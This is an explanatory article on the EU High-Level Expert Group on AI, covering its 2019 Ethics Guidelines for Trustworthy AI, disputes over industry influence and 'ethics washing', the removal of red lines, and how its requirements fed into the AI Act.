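# The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and its legacy for the AI Act

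## What was the expert group, and what did its Guidelines say?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a panel of 52 people who advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, from June 2018 to July 2020. Its best-known work is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of 8 April 2019 (the Guidelines). The Guidelines are voluntary and give companies, public bodies and anyone else who builds or uses AI a set of principles, seven requirements and a questionnaire for checking a system against those requirements. The EU now also has a binding law on AI, the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. The Commission has described the seven requirements as guiding its legislative steps on AI.

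### Origins and mandate

The Commission presented its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, after the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, had asked for a European approach. The strategy aimed to increase investment in AI, prepare for its social and economic effects, and ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework. The expert group was part of the third aim. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is the fullest inside account of the group's work. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission, so the account is well informed and also partly a defence.

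Ethical codes for AI were multiplying at the time. Denmark, Finland, Germany, the UK, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai had each started work on one, and several non-governmental initiatives had published their own. A firm that sold software across the EU could not easily tell which code to follow. The Commission therefore wanted one European text, and wanted it to be more practical than the existing lists of abstract principles.

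The Commission asked the group to write two documents. Ethics guidelines would tell practitioners how to bring their systems into line with ethical principles, beyond what the law already required. Policy and investment recommendations would advise the EU institutions and the member states, and could call for new legislation if the group saw a need. Smuha uses this division to answer critics who objected that the Guidelines had no legal force, arguing that their complaint was misdirected because the Commission had asked for a non-binding text.

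The group could advise the Commission but not make law. The same is true of all the Commission's expert groups, of which around 700 are active. The Commission decides what to do with their advice, and it seldom responds with a Communication, a formal policy statement that needs the agreement of all the commissioners. It issued one on the day the Guidelines came out, supporting the seven requirements and encouraging everyone who develops or uses AI to apply them. The Communication gave the Guidelines more political weight than most expert advice receives, but no legal force.

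After the first year the Commission extended the mandate by another, and the group finished with four main documents.

| Document | Date | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | 8 April 2019 | Voluntary guidance for people who develop, deploy or use AI |
| Policy and Investment Recommendations | 26 June 2019 | 33 recommendations to EU institutions and member states |
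| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) | 17 July 2020 | Final version of the self-assessment questionnaire |
| Sectoral Considerations | July 2020 | How the recommendations might work in the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and the Internet of Things |

### Nine meetings and a public draft

The Commission chose the members through an open call. They came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. Some were academics in law, philosophy, computer science or engineering. Others represented companies, consumer organisations, NGOs or trade unions, and the balance between these groups was later disputed.

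The group had little time. It first met on 28 June 2018 and had to give the Commission a draft by the end of that year and a final text in March 2019, while also preparing its second report. Smuha mentions another Commission expert group, on digital change in the labour market, that also had nine months but only nine members. Some of the sharpest complaints about the timetable came from within the AI HLEG. It held nine meetings before adopting the Guidelines, the last on 18 and 19 March 2019.

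The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) went out for public comment on 18 December 2018. It drew more than 500 comments over six weeks, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and representatives of the member states added theirs at a meeting in January. The text changed considerably in the three months between the draft and the final version.

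The draft had two components of Trustworthy AI, and the final text has three. The first component in the draft, "ethical purpose", covered fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles. Commenters objected that this conflated law and ethics, and some saw a risk of "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace binding rules. The group appointed a small legal task force of its members to review the text, and the final version separates what is lawful from what is ethical. The group also dropped one of the draft's five principles, beneficence (the duty to do good), which Smuha lists among the points members disputed most.

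Ten requirements became seven, mostly by merger, judging by their names. The seven combine robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, "design for all" with non-discrimination, and human autonomy with human oversight. Only societal and environmental well-being has no obvious predecessor among the ten.

Some disagreements outlasted the consultation. The draft contained the sentence "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks", and some readers found its tone too optimistic, others too negative. The longest argument was about artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, and "artificial moral agents", systems that would reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them. Members broadly accepted that long-term risks deserve attention, but they were still debating whether these two were such risks in the last hour of the last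 meeting.

Under its rules of procedure, the group adopted documents by consensus. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did. Smuha concludes that no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. That is probably too strong, given two facts in Smuha's own footnotes. The standard rules for such groups allow a vote if consensus fails, so a lone objector could have been outvoted. The first page of the Guidelines also carries a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them; the consensus was on the document as a whole. The absence of dissents shows only that all 52 members were willing to put their names to the text.

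### Components, principles, requirements

The Guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete, beginning with a definition of Trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. This means that it complies with all applicable laws, adheres to ethical principles and values, and works dependably, both technically and in its social setting. Robustness matters because a system built with good intentions can still do damage. The group wrote that each component is "necessary but not sufficient". A lawful system might still be unethical, for example, since laws "are not always up to speed with technological developments". Following the Guidelines does not excuse anyone from following the law.

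Critics objected to the word "trustworthy", arguing that trust exists between people and makes no sense when directed at a machine. In reply, the group extended the term to cover both the system and the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it, throughout the system's life. So a company with an accurate model can still fall short of Trustworthy AI if it has no procedure for handling complaints.

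In the first chapter, the group drew four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability roughly means that people should be able to understand how a system works and why it produced a given result. Starting from rights was practical because the 52 members had very different backgrounds and needed common ground, and human rights were the closest thing to a morality that all of them, and perhaps readers outside Europe, already accepted.

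The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The parts of each requirement follow Smuha's list, and the explanations of the first four draw on Ó Fathaigh's (2019) short legal summary, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

1. Human agency and oversight: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. AI should leave people able to make informed decisions, and people should be able to supervise it.
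2. Technical robustness and safety: resilience to attack, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Developers should prevent risks in advance and not wait to repair the damage.
3. Privacy and data governance: respect for privacy, the quality and integrity of data, and control over access to it. The protection has to last for the system's whole life.
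4. Transparency: traceability (records that let someone reconstruct how a result came about), explainability, and communication with the people concerned. It applies to the data, the system and the business model behind it.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility and universal design (making a product usable by the widest possible range of people), and the participation of those whom the system affects.
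6. Societal and environmental well-being: sustainability and environmental friendliness, social impact, and effects on society and democracy. In the final questionnaire this stretches from carbon emissions to the de-skilling of workers.
7. Accountability: auditability, the minimisation and reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress for people whom a system has harmed.

The seven requirements are very different in kind. An engineer can measure accuracy, but redress depends on how an organisation treats complaints, and no developer alone can settle how a product affects democracy. The group still meant all seven to apply to every AI system, while accepting that their application would vary with the context. Its draft contrasted a system that recommends songs with one that recommends a critical medical treatment.

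The third chapter is the assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for the people building or using a system. Members were reluctant to release it untested, but they ran out of time to try it on a few use cases as planned and published it in April 2019 as a version for piloting. The final list followed on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It has more than a hundred questions. The AI HLEG's web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lets organisations pick the elements relevant to their system and add others. The group had warned in its draft that Trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes", but a questionnaire that organisations fill in and mark themselves plainly invites box-ticking.

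The Guidelines end with examples of beneficial uses of AI and of "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. The group's members also disagreed about how firmly to word those concerns.

### Fairness, from principle to question

Fairness appears in all the layers. In the draft, the group still called the principle justice and described distributive justice as the issue of "who will benefit from AI and who will not". That concern is uncontroversial but very hard to apply to a piece of software.

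In the fifth requirement of the final list, the group was more specific, tracing discrimination to inadvertent historic bias in the data, incomplete data, and bad governance. It said that, where possible, developers should remove discriminatory bias while collecting the data.

Suppose a company is building software that ranks job applicants. Before it starts on the list of questions, it should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The first question the AI HLEG suggests in *Fundamental Rights* is whether the system could discriminate against people on grounds such as sex, race, ethnic origin, language or religion. The questions on bias itself are in the part of the final list that also circulates separately under the title *Accountability*. The company has to say whether its data represent the people the system will judge, whether it tested the system on specific groups, whether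 it monitors for bias throughout the system's life, and whether people can report problems. It then has to say whether it considered other definitions of fairness before choosing the one it uses.

Defining fairness is hard because the definitions can conflict. The company might call its software fair if it shortlists men and women at the same rate, or if equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted. When the men and women who apply differ in their qualifications, software that meets one definition will generally fail the other. The follow-up questions are whether the company consulted the affected communities about the right definition, for example through representatives of elderly people and people with disabilities, and whether it has a quantitative measure to test the definition it chose.

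The list does not settle which definition of fairness is right or how large a gap between groups is tolerable. The company could answer yes to every question and still release a system that a rejected applicant would have good reason to call unfair. If the development team answers honestly, the questions still have some value because they can draw attention to a choice the team might otherwise make by default.

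### When principles conflict

The requirements can conflict. The draft gave two examples: transparency can make misuse easier, and efforts to find and correct bias may conflict with privacy. In the recruitment case, a company that wants to know whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority needs data on its applicants' ethnicity, which is the kind of data that privacy rules protect most strictly. The draft's summary guidance said only that developers should be mindful of such conflicts and should communicate and document the trade-offs. Commenters asked for more, and the group added a section on trade-offs to the final text.

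The Guidelines state that some fundamental rights and the principles tied to them are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and name human dignity as an example. A developer may weigh some accuracy against some explainability, but may not weigh dignity against profit or convenience. The group concluded that if a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form".

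The last three words soften the rule a little, because they let the developer redesign the system and try again. The larger weakness is that the Guidelines are voluntary, so the organisation that wants to release the product also judges whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

The group's final assessment list puts trade-offs under accountability and sets out a procedure for handling them. The organisation identifies the interests and values at stake. If they conflict, it openly acknowledges the trade-off and evaluates it by the risk to safety and ethical principles, including fundamental rights. It gives and documents the reasons for its decision, and provides redress if harm follows. The corresponding question is whether the organisation has a process for recording such conflicts and explaining its decisions, and none of the accountability questions is about whether the project should have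 stopped.

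## Did industry dominate the group, and was the result ethics washing?

Almost as soon as the Guidelines came out, Thomas Metzinger, who had signed them, attacked them in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the expert group for the European University Association. In his op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the text the best in the world on its subject, but also a case of "ethical white-washing" for which he blamed industry. There is good evidence that companies had a great deal of influence in the group, but it is much harder to show that the Guidelines were a device for holding off regulation.

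### Counting the members

Published counts disagree about both the size of the group and industry's share of it. In slides from March 2019, available on the European Parliament's website, Metzinger divided the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta added lobbying associations to the same 23, which gave industry 26 seats, half the total. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counts 26 members from industry, but out of 56. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), a reply to a question from the European Parliament, then-commissioner Thierry Breton said the group ended with 50 members, 23 of them from industry.

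| Count | Total | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metzinger's slides (European Parliament) | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 | no separate figure |
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 | no figure | 10 | no figure |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |

The totals differ because some members left and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list. Breton's 50 are the members at the end, and EUobserver's 56 probably include everyone who served at any time. The industry figure depends on how one classifies trade associations such as DigitalEurope, which represents Google, Apple, Microsoft and many other technology firms in Brussels. Metzinger's three categories already add up to 52, so he must have put the associations into one of them, most likely civil society. The Commission reaches its civil society figure of ten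 only by adding four public bodies to six organisations.

Industry therefore held between 44% and 50% of the seats. *Laying down the law on AI*, a statement by Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, overstates this as "a majority of business representatives". But even by the Commission's figures, the group had almost four members from industry for each one from civil society.

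Some firms were also represented more than once. Ursula Pachl, who sat on the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was basically there three times, through its own AI expert, DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a member of SAP's supervisory board. No academic specialist in data protection had a seat, and only four members were experts in ethics. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only because one of its member unions gave one up, and its representative, Thiébault Weber, told EUobserver that the process was not democratic at all. EUobserver also found internal documents showing that the Commission had planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

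The Commission's defence is that ethics was only part of the group's job. Breton wrote that the group also had to advise on investment and policy, for which the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. Smuha adds that companies would be the ones putting the voluntary guidelines into practice. These are decent reasons for including many companies, but they do not explain why there were so few consumer groups and trade unions.

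### Money behind the academics

The counts treat academics as independent of industry, which EUobserver also questioned. It found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. These institutions include the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft.

The most prominent case is Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford. Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab that he headed. While on the group, he published a paper on AI principles for which he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook. In 2019 he also joined Google's advisory council on AI, which Google cancelled a week after announcing it. The group took the five principles in its draft from AI4People, a project whose main paper lists Floridi as first author. Another member, Andrea Renda, held the "Google Chair of Digital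 Innovation" at the College of Europe and worked at a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

Both deny that the money influenced their work. Floridi said he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom and without influence from funders. Renda said he was an independent member and acted as one, and that Google had no part in choosing him for the chair and never interfered in his work. The Commission required members who sat in a personal capacity to declare their interests, and Breton said it scrutinised the declarations. When EUobserver asked to see them, the Commission refused because they contained personal data, so nobody outside the Commission can check them.

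An institution's funding is weak evidence about what its employees think. Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna, which is on EUobserver's list, told the same journalists that members were angry when Google's representative proposed pasting part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, because of what Google does in practice. Weber recalled that the group rejected the proposal. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, and it campaigned for bans. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto gave EUobserver a more plausible account of how funding works, in which money need not change anyone's mind. Academics who are critical of the big companies are less likely to apply for posts that those companies pay for, he said, so friendlier views end up over-represented. That would tilt a panel even if all its members were honest.

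### From red lines to critical concerns

Metzinger's main evidence is what happened to the red lines, the uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. He says the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, to draft them. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

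An early version of the Guidelines did contain such a list. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a leaked draft with a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", on applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the public draft of December 2018, the section had become "Critical concerns raised by AI". In it, the group admitted that its members had not agreed on how far these uses were a concern, and asked for the public's views. All four topics remained in some form, but with much softer demands.

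| Proposed red line | Treatment in the published draft (AI HLEG) |
| --- | --- |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's resolution on such weapons, with a note that they can also reduce collateral damage |
| Citizen scoring | A warning about large-scale moral scoring by public authorities; for narrower scoring, full transparency and ideally an opt-out |
| Automatic identification | "Proportionate use", and new ways for people to give consent that someone can verify |
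| Covert AI | Developers should make sure people know, or can find out, that they are dealing with a machine |

The editing was not thorough. A few pages earlier in the same chapter, the group still wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is effectively a red line.

The cause of the change is less certain. EUobserver reported that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger after several meetings to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. According to Metzinger, industry members had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." EUobserver does not date the ultimatum, but the heading had changed by December, so the public consultation cannot have caused the change. Klöver and Fanta noted that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

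In its public comment on the draft, Microsoft praised the group for choosing "concerns" over "red lines", according to a spring 2019 magazine article that a blog reposted as *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021). Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope and a member of the group, said in the same article that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted toward industry.

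The change of wording is documented, as is the satisfaction of at least one large company. The claim that industry members pushed for the change comes from two participants, Metzinger and Pachl. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term disappeared, and Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. Only Metzinger reports the ultimatum. Later retellings add little. *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Molavi Vasse'i, 2019), a law journal article, repeats the story, but its source is Metzinger's own newspaper article.

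Two details complicate the picture of ethicists against companies. One of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for a company. And Metzinger overstated the loss when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document contained "no more non-negotiable ethical principles". The final text does treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and he conceded on his own slides that there can be situations in which no acceptable trade-off exists. However, the group did give up naming particular uses that should be banned. Without a ban on citizen scoring, a government that accepts dignity as absolute can still decide for itself whether its scoring system violates that dignity.

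### Long-term risks shrink to a footnote

Metzinger also lost an argument with fellow academics, over a subsection of the December draft on "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were artificial consciousness (systems with subjective experience), artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision, with each generation building a more powerful one. The group wrote that these scenarios were speculative and perhaps very unlikely but could cause very great harm, and it recommended spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

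The footnotes gave the reasoning. Conscious machines might suffer, possibly in large numbers, and might have to be given rights. Moral agents would make it harder to keep humans responsible. A system that repeatedly rewrites itself might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

The group said in the draft that this subsection was highly controversial. Klöver and Fanta reported that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, an ethicist, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, but they do not name a source for this or print a reply from Floridi or Dignum. Olle Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, recalled in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger also worked on some late text, none of which was kept. In the final version, the three scenarios appear in a footnote,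 which records that some members see them as possible long-term risks and "many others consider this unrealistic".

This fits Smuha's remark that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence. They do not include the red lines, on which members seem to have divided more closely by group. Nobody has reported that companies wanted the passage removed, although Floridi had funding from Google.

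### What Metzinger meant by ethics washing

Wagner's *Ethics as an escape* (2018) used the term "ethics washing" before Metzinger did, to describe ethics as a way out of regulation. On his slides, Metzinger defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. He applied the term widely, and at a conference of university leaders he criticised the Technical University of Munich for taking $7.5 million from Facebook for an AI ethics centre (Times Higher Education, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, 2019). He also told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation.

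The op-ed opens with what he called good news, that Europe had taken the lead in the global debate on AI ethics. He was not proud of the Guidelines, which were a compromise, but said that neither the United States nor China had anything comparable. He thought the Guidelines' legal grounding in European fundamental values was excellent and their selection of abstract principles at least acceptable. But he thought the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been lost.

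In a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. In his view, the story about trustworthiness was therefore really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". He called the Guidelines lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. He thought they covered up hard problems such as explainability with rhetoric and claimed knowledge that nobody has. He also argued that industry was using ethical debates to buy time.

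He then asked who could still draw red lines. He ruled out the United States under Donald Trump as morally discredited and China because of its mass surveillance, which left the new European Commission that would start work later that year. He argued that universities and civil society should take the debate back from industry soon, because he expected the chance to control the future of AI even partially to close within a few years. In his slides, he proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network for education across the universities.

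### How far Smuha's reply succeeds

Smuha's article came out four months later. Her main argument about industry's influence rests on the consensus rule, but it doesn't address the complaint about the red lines. Such a rule makes it hard to force a sentence into a text, but a determined minority can easily keep one out by refusing to agree. If industry members did threaten to leave, the consensus rule gave their threat its force, and the same applies to Floridi and Dignum. Metzinger could also have used the rule, but he signed, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole document on his authority.

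Her point about the non-binding mandate is a stronger reply to the charge of ethics washing. The group also stated in the Guidelines that they were not meant to replace or deter regulation. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) are otherwise critical of the Guidelines but accept that the group had no power to write binding rules. But the Commission chose the mandate, and Metzinger had accused politicians as well as companies, so this reply clears the group but not the Commission.

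Under Metzinger's definition, a debate is ethics washing only if its purpose is to delay or replace rules. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that the Commission or the companies on the panel had that purpose. There is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the Guidelines late, and they thought this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But a tight timetable explains the pause just as well, and the Recommendations still appeared in June 2019, when the Commission wanted them. Molavi Vasse’i argues that, whatever anyone's motives, adding another set of principles to the more than 80 that already existed put off the real task of enforcing human rights law, which is already binding and has methods for resolving conflicts between rights.

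Smuha presents the group's separation of law from ethics as an answer to the critics, but making "lawful" a separate component also allowed the group to set it aside and concentrate on the other two. Access Now complained that the Guidelines entirely omitted the legal component, and asked the Commission to map which laws apply to AI and where the gaps are.

The group partly met Metzinger's objection to the word "trustworthy". By extending the term to the people and organisations around a system, it accepted that a machine cannot earn trust by itself. The untrustworthy company with excellent software in his example would fail the group's definition. But the company fills in the assessment list itself, and a dishonest one will give itself good marks. The word's meaning also remains unsettled in the academic literature. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) found apparent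 agreement that AI should be trustworthy, but much less clarity about what that involves.

Stamboliev and Christiaens think the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" was useful because it let groups with different aims join one coalition. Engineers can read the term as a call for robustness, and ethicists can read it as a call for restraint. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau called such a term an empty signifier. They argue that industry has the upper hand in this coalition. In their view, the Guidelines take it for granted that there will be more AI and use ethics to limit the damage. The section on tensions covers conflicts between ethical principles but leaves out the more common conflict between ethics and profit, as when an employer wants a cheap way to screen CVs and the software turns out to be biased against women. They also argue that the questions in the assessment list make sense only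 if the reader is a manager.

The point about profit is a good one. The claim that the group never allowed the question of whether to pursue an AI project at all is less convincing, since the final text tells developers not to proceed if they can find no acceptable trade-off. A close reading can also show whom the wording favours, but not who put it there. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), an industry-friendly think tank, was unhappy too, complaining that the draft's negative tone could put European students off a career in AI.

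In the op-ed, Metzinger had criticised the Guidelines for pursuing future markets, but he later became warmer towards selling trustworthiness. In 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher on the group, still objected to calling a technology trustworthy, but they praised the Commission for its emphasis on trustworthiness in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background). In 2021 he told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right: if people cannot trust American and Chinese technology, ethically trustworthy products could be Europe's selling point.

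## How did voluntary guidelines lead to a law?

The expert group published its second report, the Recommendations, on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the Guidelines. The members had not managed to name particular uses of AI that Europe should ban in the Guidelines, but the Recommendations called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and asked the Commission to consider binding rules for companies.

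This went further than the Commission had planned. In 2018 it was resisting calls for new laws on AI, according to *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had only just taken effect. Officials expected it to guard against the risks of AI, and it would have been hard for them to call it outdated in its first year. Industry was also warning that regulation would push Europe further behind the United States and China.

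### The Recommendations of June 2019

The group was strictest about the public sector, where it wanted the Guidelines to become mandatory. For private companies, it asked the Commission to consider requiring a "trustworthy AI" assessment, including a fundamental rights impact assessment, and consultation with stakeholders. Other possible requirements were traceability, auditability (the ability to inspect a system and its records), oversight before a system goes into use, and effective redress. These requirements were meant for systems that could significantly affect human lives, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2019) noted.

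It also recommended that the strictness of any new rules depend on the risk. For "unacceptable" risks or threats of substantial harm, it recommended a precautionary approach, which means acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete.

Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019) reported the group's call for a ban on mass scoring and for tight regulation of AI that identifies threats to national security. ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group had founded, summarised the recommendations in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. According to this summary, governments should refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance, counter commercial surveillance, and avoid unjustified biometric tracking and profiling. The term "red lines" also returned, although the group left defining them for later.

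Much of the report was vaguer than this. Access Now's press report *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* counted the proposals on scoring and surveillance among the relatively few concrete ones. The expert group only asked the Commission to "consider" the binding duties for companies.

Access Now, whose European policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, welcomed the call for a ban on citizen scoring but objected that the report's overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible. Hidvegi said that Europe needed clarity on safeguards, red lines and enforcement, not more AI in every sector. A large part of the report does deal with uptake, including investment, help for small firms, and partnerships between governments and companies. The Commission had asked for advice on investment, which meant that the same 52 people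 had to promote AI and propose limits on it.

Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, made a more basic criticism in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020). He found significant deficits in the group's framing of the issues, its representation and its expertise, and thought it had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy. If a few companies control the data and computing services on which others depend, rules for individual AI systems do not change that. The group did propose that competition authorities take a company's data advantages into account, according to ALLAI's summary, but this is one of more than a hundred detailed recommendations.

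In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation criticized the group from the other side. Chivot praised its warning against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" but wanted all assessments to stay voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that carried them out. Chivot also saw little evidence that AI from outside Europe was untrustworthy, or that there was a significant market for products sold as ethical. This criticism suggests that industry did not fully control the text, since companies would probably have kept mandatory assessments out of it.

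### What the pilot tested

The group began piloting the assessment list on the day it published the Recommendations. Stakeholders had until 1 December 2019 to try the questions and comment through an online survey on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The group also planned interviews with selected people from the private and public sectors. The revised list was due in early 2020 but came out in July.

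The group asked about the fundamental rights impact assessment under human agency and oversight in the pilot version, but moved the assessment ahead of all the questions in the final version.

The European Commission later used the pilot to argue for the AI Act. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) described the proposed legal requirements as derived from the Guidelines and "piloted by more than 350 organisations". This considerably overstates what the pilot tested. The organisations had volunteered to test a questionnaire that they marked themselves, with no penalty for a bad answer. Their experience can show whether developers understand the questions, but it provides little evidence about the cost of meeting a legal requirement or whether an inspector could check compliance.

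### A promise and a White Paper

In July 2019, a few weeks after the Recommendations, the incoming president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence" within 100 days of taking office. In the 2025 chapter, Smuha, who coordinated the group, leaves open whether its work prompted the promise: "Whether a catalyst or not, we will never know." Smuha also describes growing public anxiety about technology companies, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved the alleged manipulation of voters through targeted political messages.

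On 19 February 2020, within the 100 days, the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document with options for a law. It proposed new obligations for high-risk AI systems only. The group's seven requirements inspired those obligations, according to Smuha, but the enforcement method came from EU product-safety law. Providers would have to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, as makers of medical devices and toys already did.

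The Commission did not adopt the group's precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. According to MIT Technology Review, it also dropped its own suggestion of a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces. The suggestion had appeared in a draft leaked in January, but the published version called only for a "broad European debate". Veale told the magazine he was not surprised, because early Commission drafts are often bolder than the final text for tactical reasons. The published version still disappointed him, coming so soon after an expert group report he considered equally lacklustre.

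Some of the group's members were angrier. Two months after the White Paper, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had drafted it without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results. The Commission had not sent the members a copy, so they read about the paper in the press. The two philosophers concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

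They objected to the content too. The Commission had ignored the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics, and the White Paper did not mention lethal autonomous weapons. They also thought the division into high and low risk was far too crude. Software moves from one use to another and its risks change over time, so a product that nobody has flagged as high-risk could enter the market and cause harm later.

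The complaint about procedure is hard to dismiss, since the final assessment list and the sectoral report came out five months after the White Paper. But the Commission already had the Guidelines and the Recommendations, and it clearly used the Guidelines. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's claim that ethics was now "completely absent" therefore goes too far. They themselves called the conformity assessments the strongest proposal in the White Paper. DigitalEurope (2020) disagreed in its response, calling such assessments challenging in practice and often not the ideal solution. It preferred to encourage internal governance based on principles, but the Commission kept the assessments.

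### The case against voluntary principles

The White Paper drew more than 1,200 responses. Only 2% of academic and research institutions and 16% of small and medium-sized companies thought existing law was sufficient. More than half of all respondents rated each of the proposed requirements as very important.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the impact assessment, it had to consider what would happen without a law, and it used this scenario to explain why ethical principles were not enough. It expected companies to keep adopting principles to reassure their customers. But the people affected by an AI system cannot enforce such principles, and no regulator has the power to check whether companies respect them. Consumers would also need an extraordinary amount of time to work out which commitments applied to which product. If untrustworthy systems did harm, the public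 might turn against AI as a whole. In the long run consumers might learn which companies to trust, but this would favour large firms with well-known brands.

The point about enforcement is strong, and critics of the Guidelines had already made it in 2019. The prediction that a law would create trust is more speculative. The European Commission cited a survey in which 65% of European companies saw a lack of trust among citizens as an obstacle to adopting AI. In another survey, in Sweden and Finland, 77% of respondents wanted companies that develop AI to be subject to ethical guidelines and regulation. These figures show low trust and a wish for rules, but not that rules would raise trust.

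The Commission considered a voluntary alternative, an EU label for trustworthy AI. Companies that chose to join would have faced monitoring and sanctions. Their self-assessment might have used the group's assessment list, so of the options considered, the label would have continued the group's work most directly. The Commission instead chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, and decided against binding requirements for all AI systems.

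### What came from the group and what did not

The best evidence of the group's influence is in the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission listed five: data quality and governance, traceability and documentation, transparency, human oversight, and a combination of accuracy, robustness and security. It said in the impact assessment that they came from the Guidelines, and repeated this almost word for word in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal. It left out some of the group's other ideas because it considered them too vague, too hard to put into practice, or already covered by other laws.

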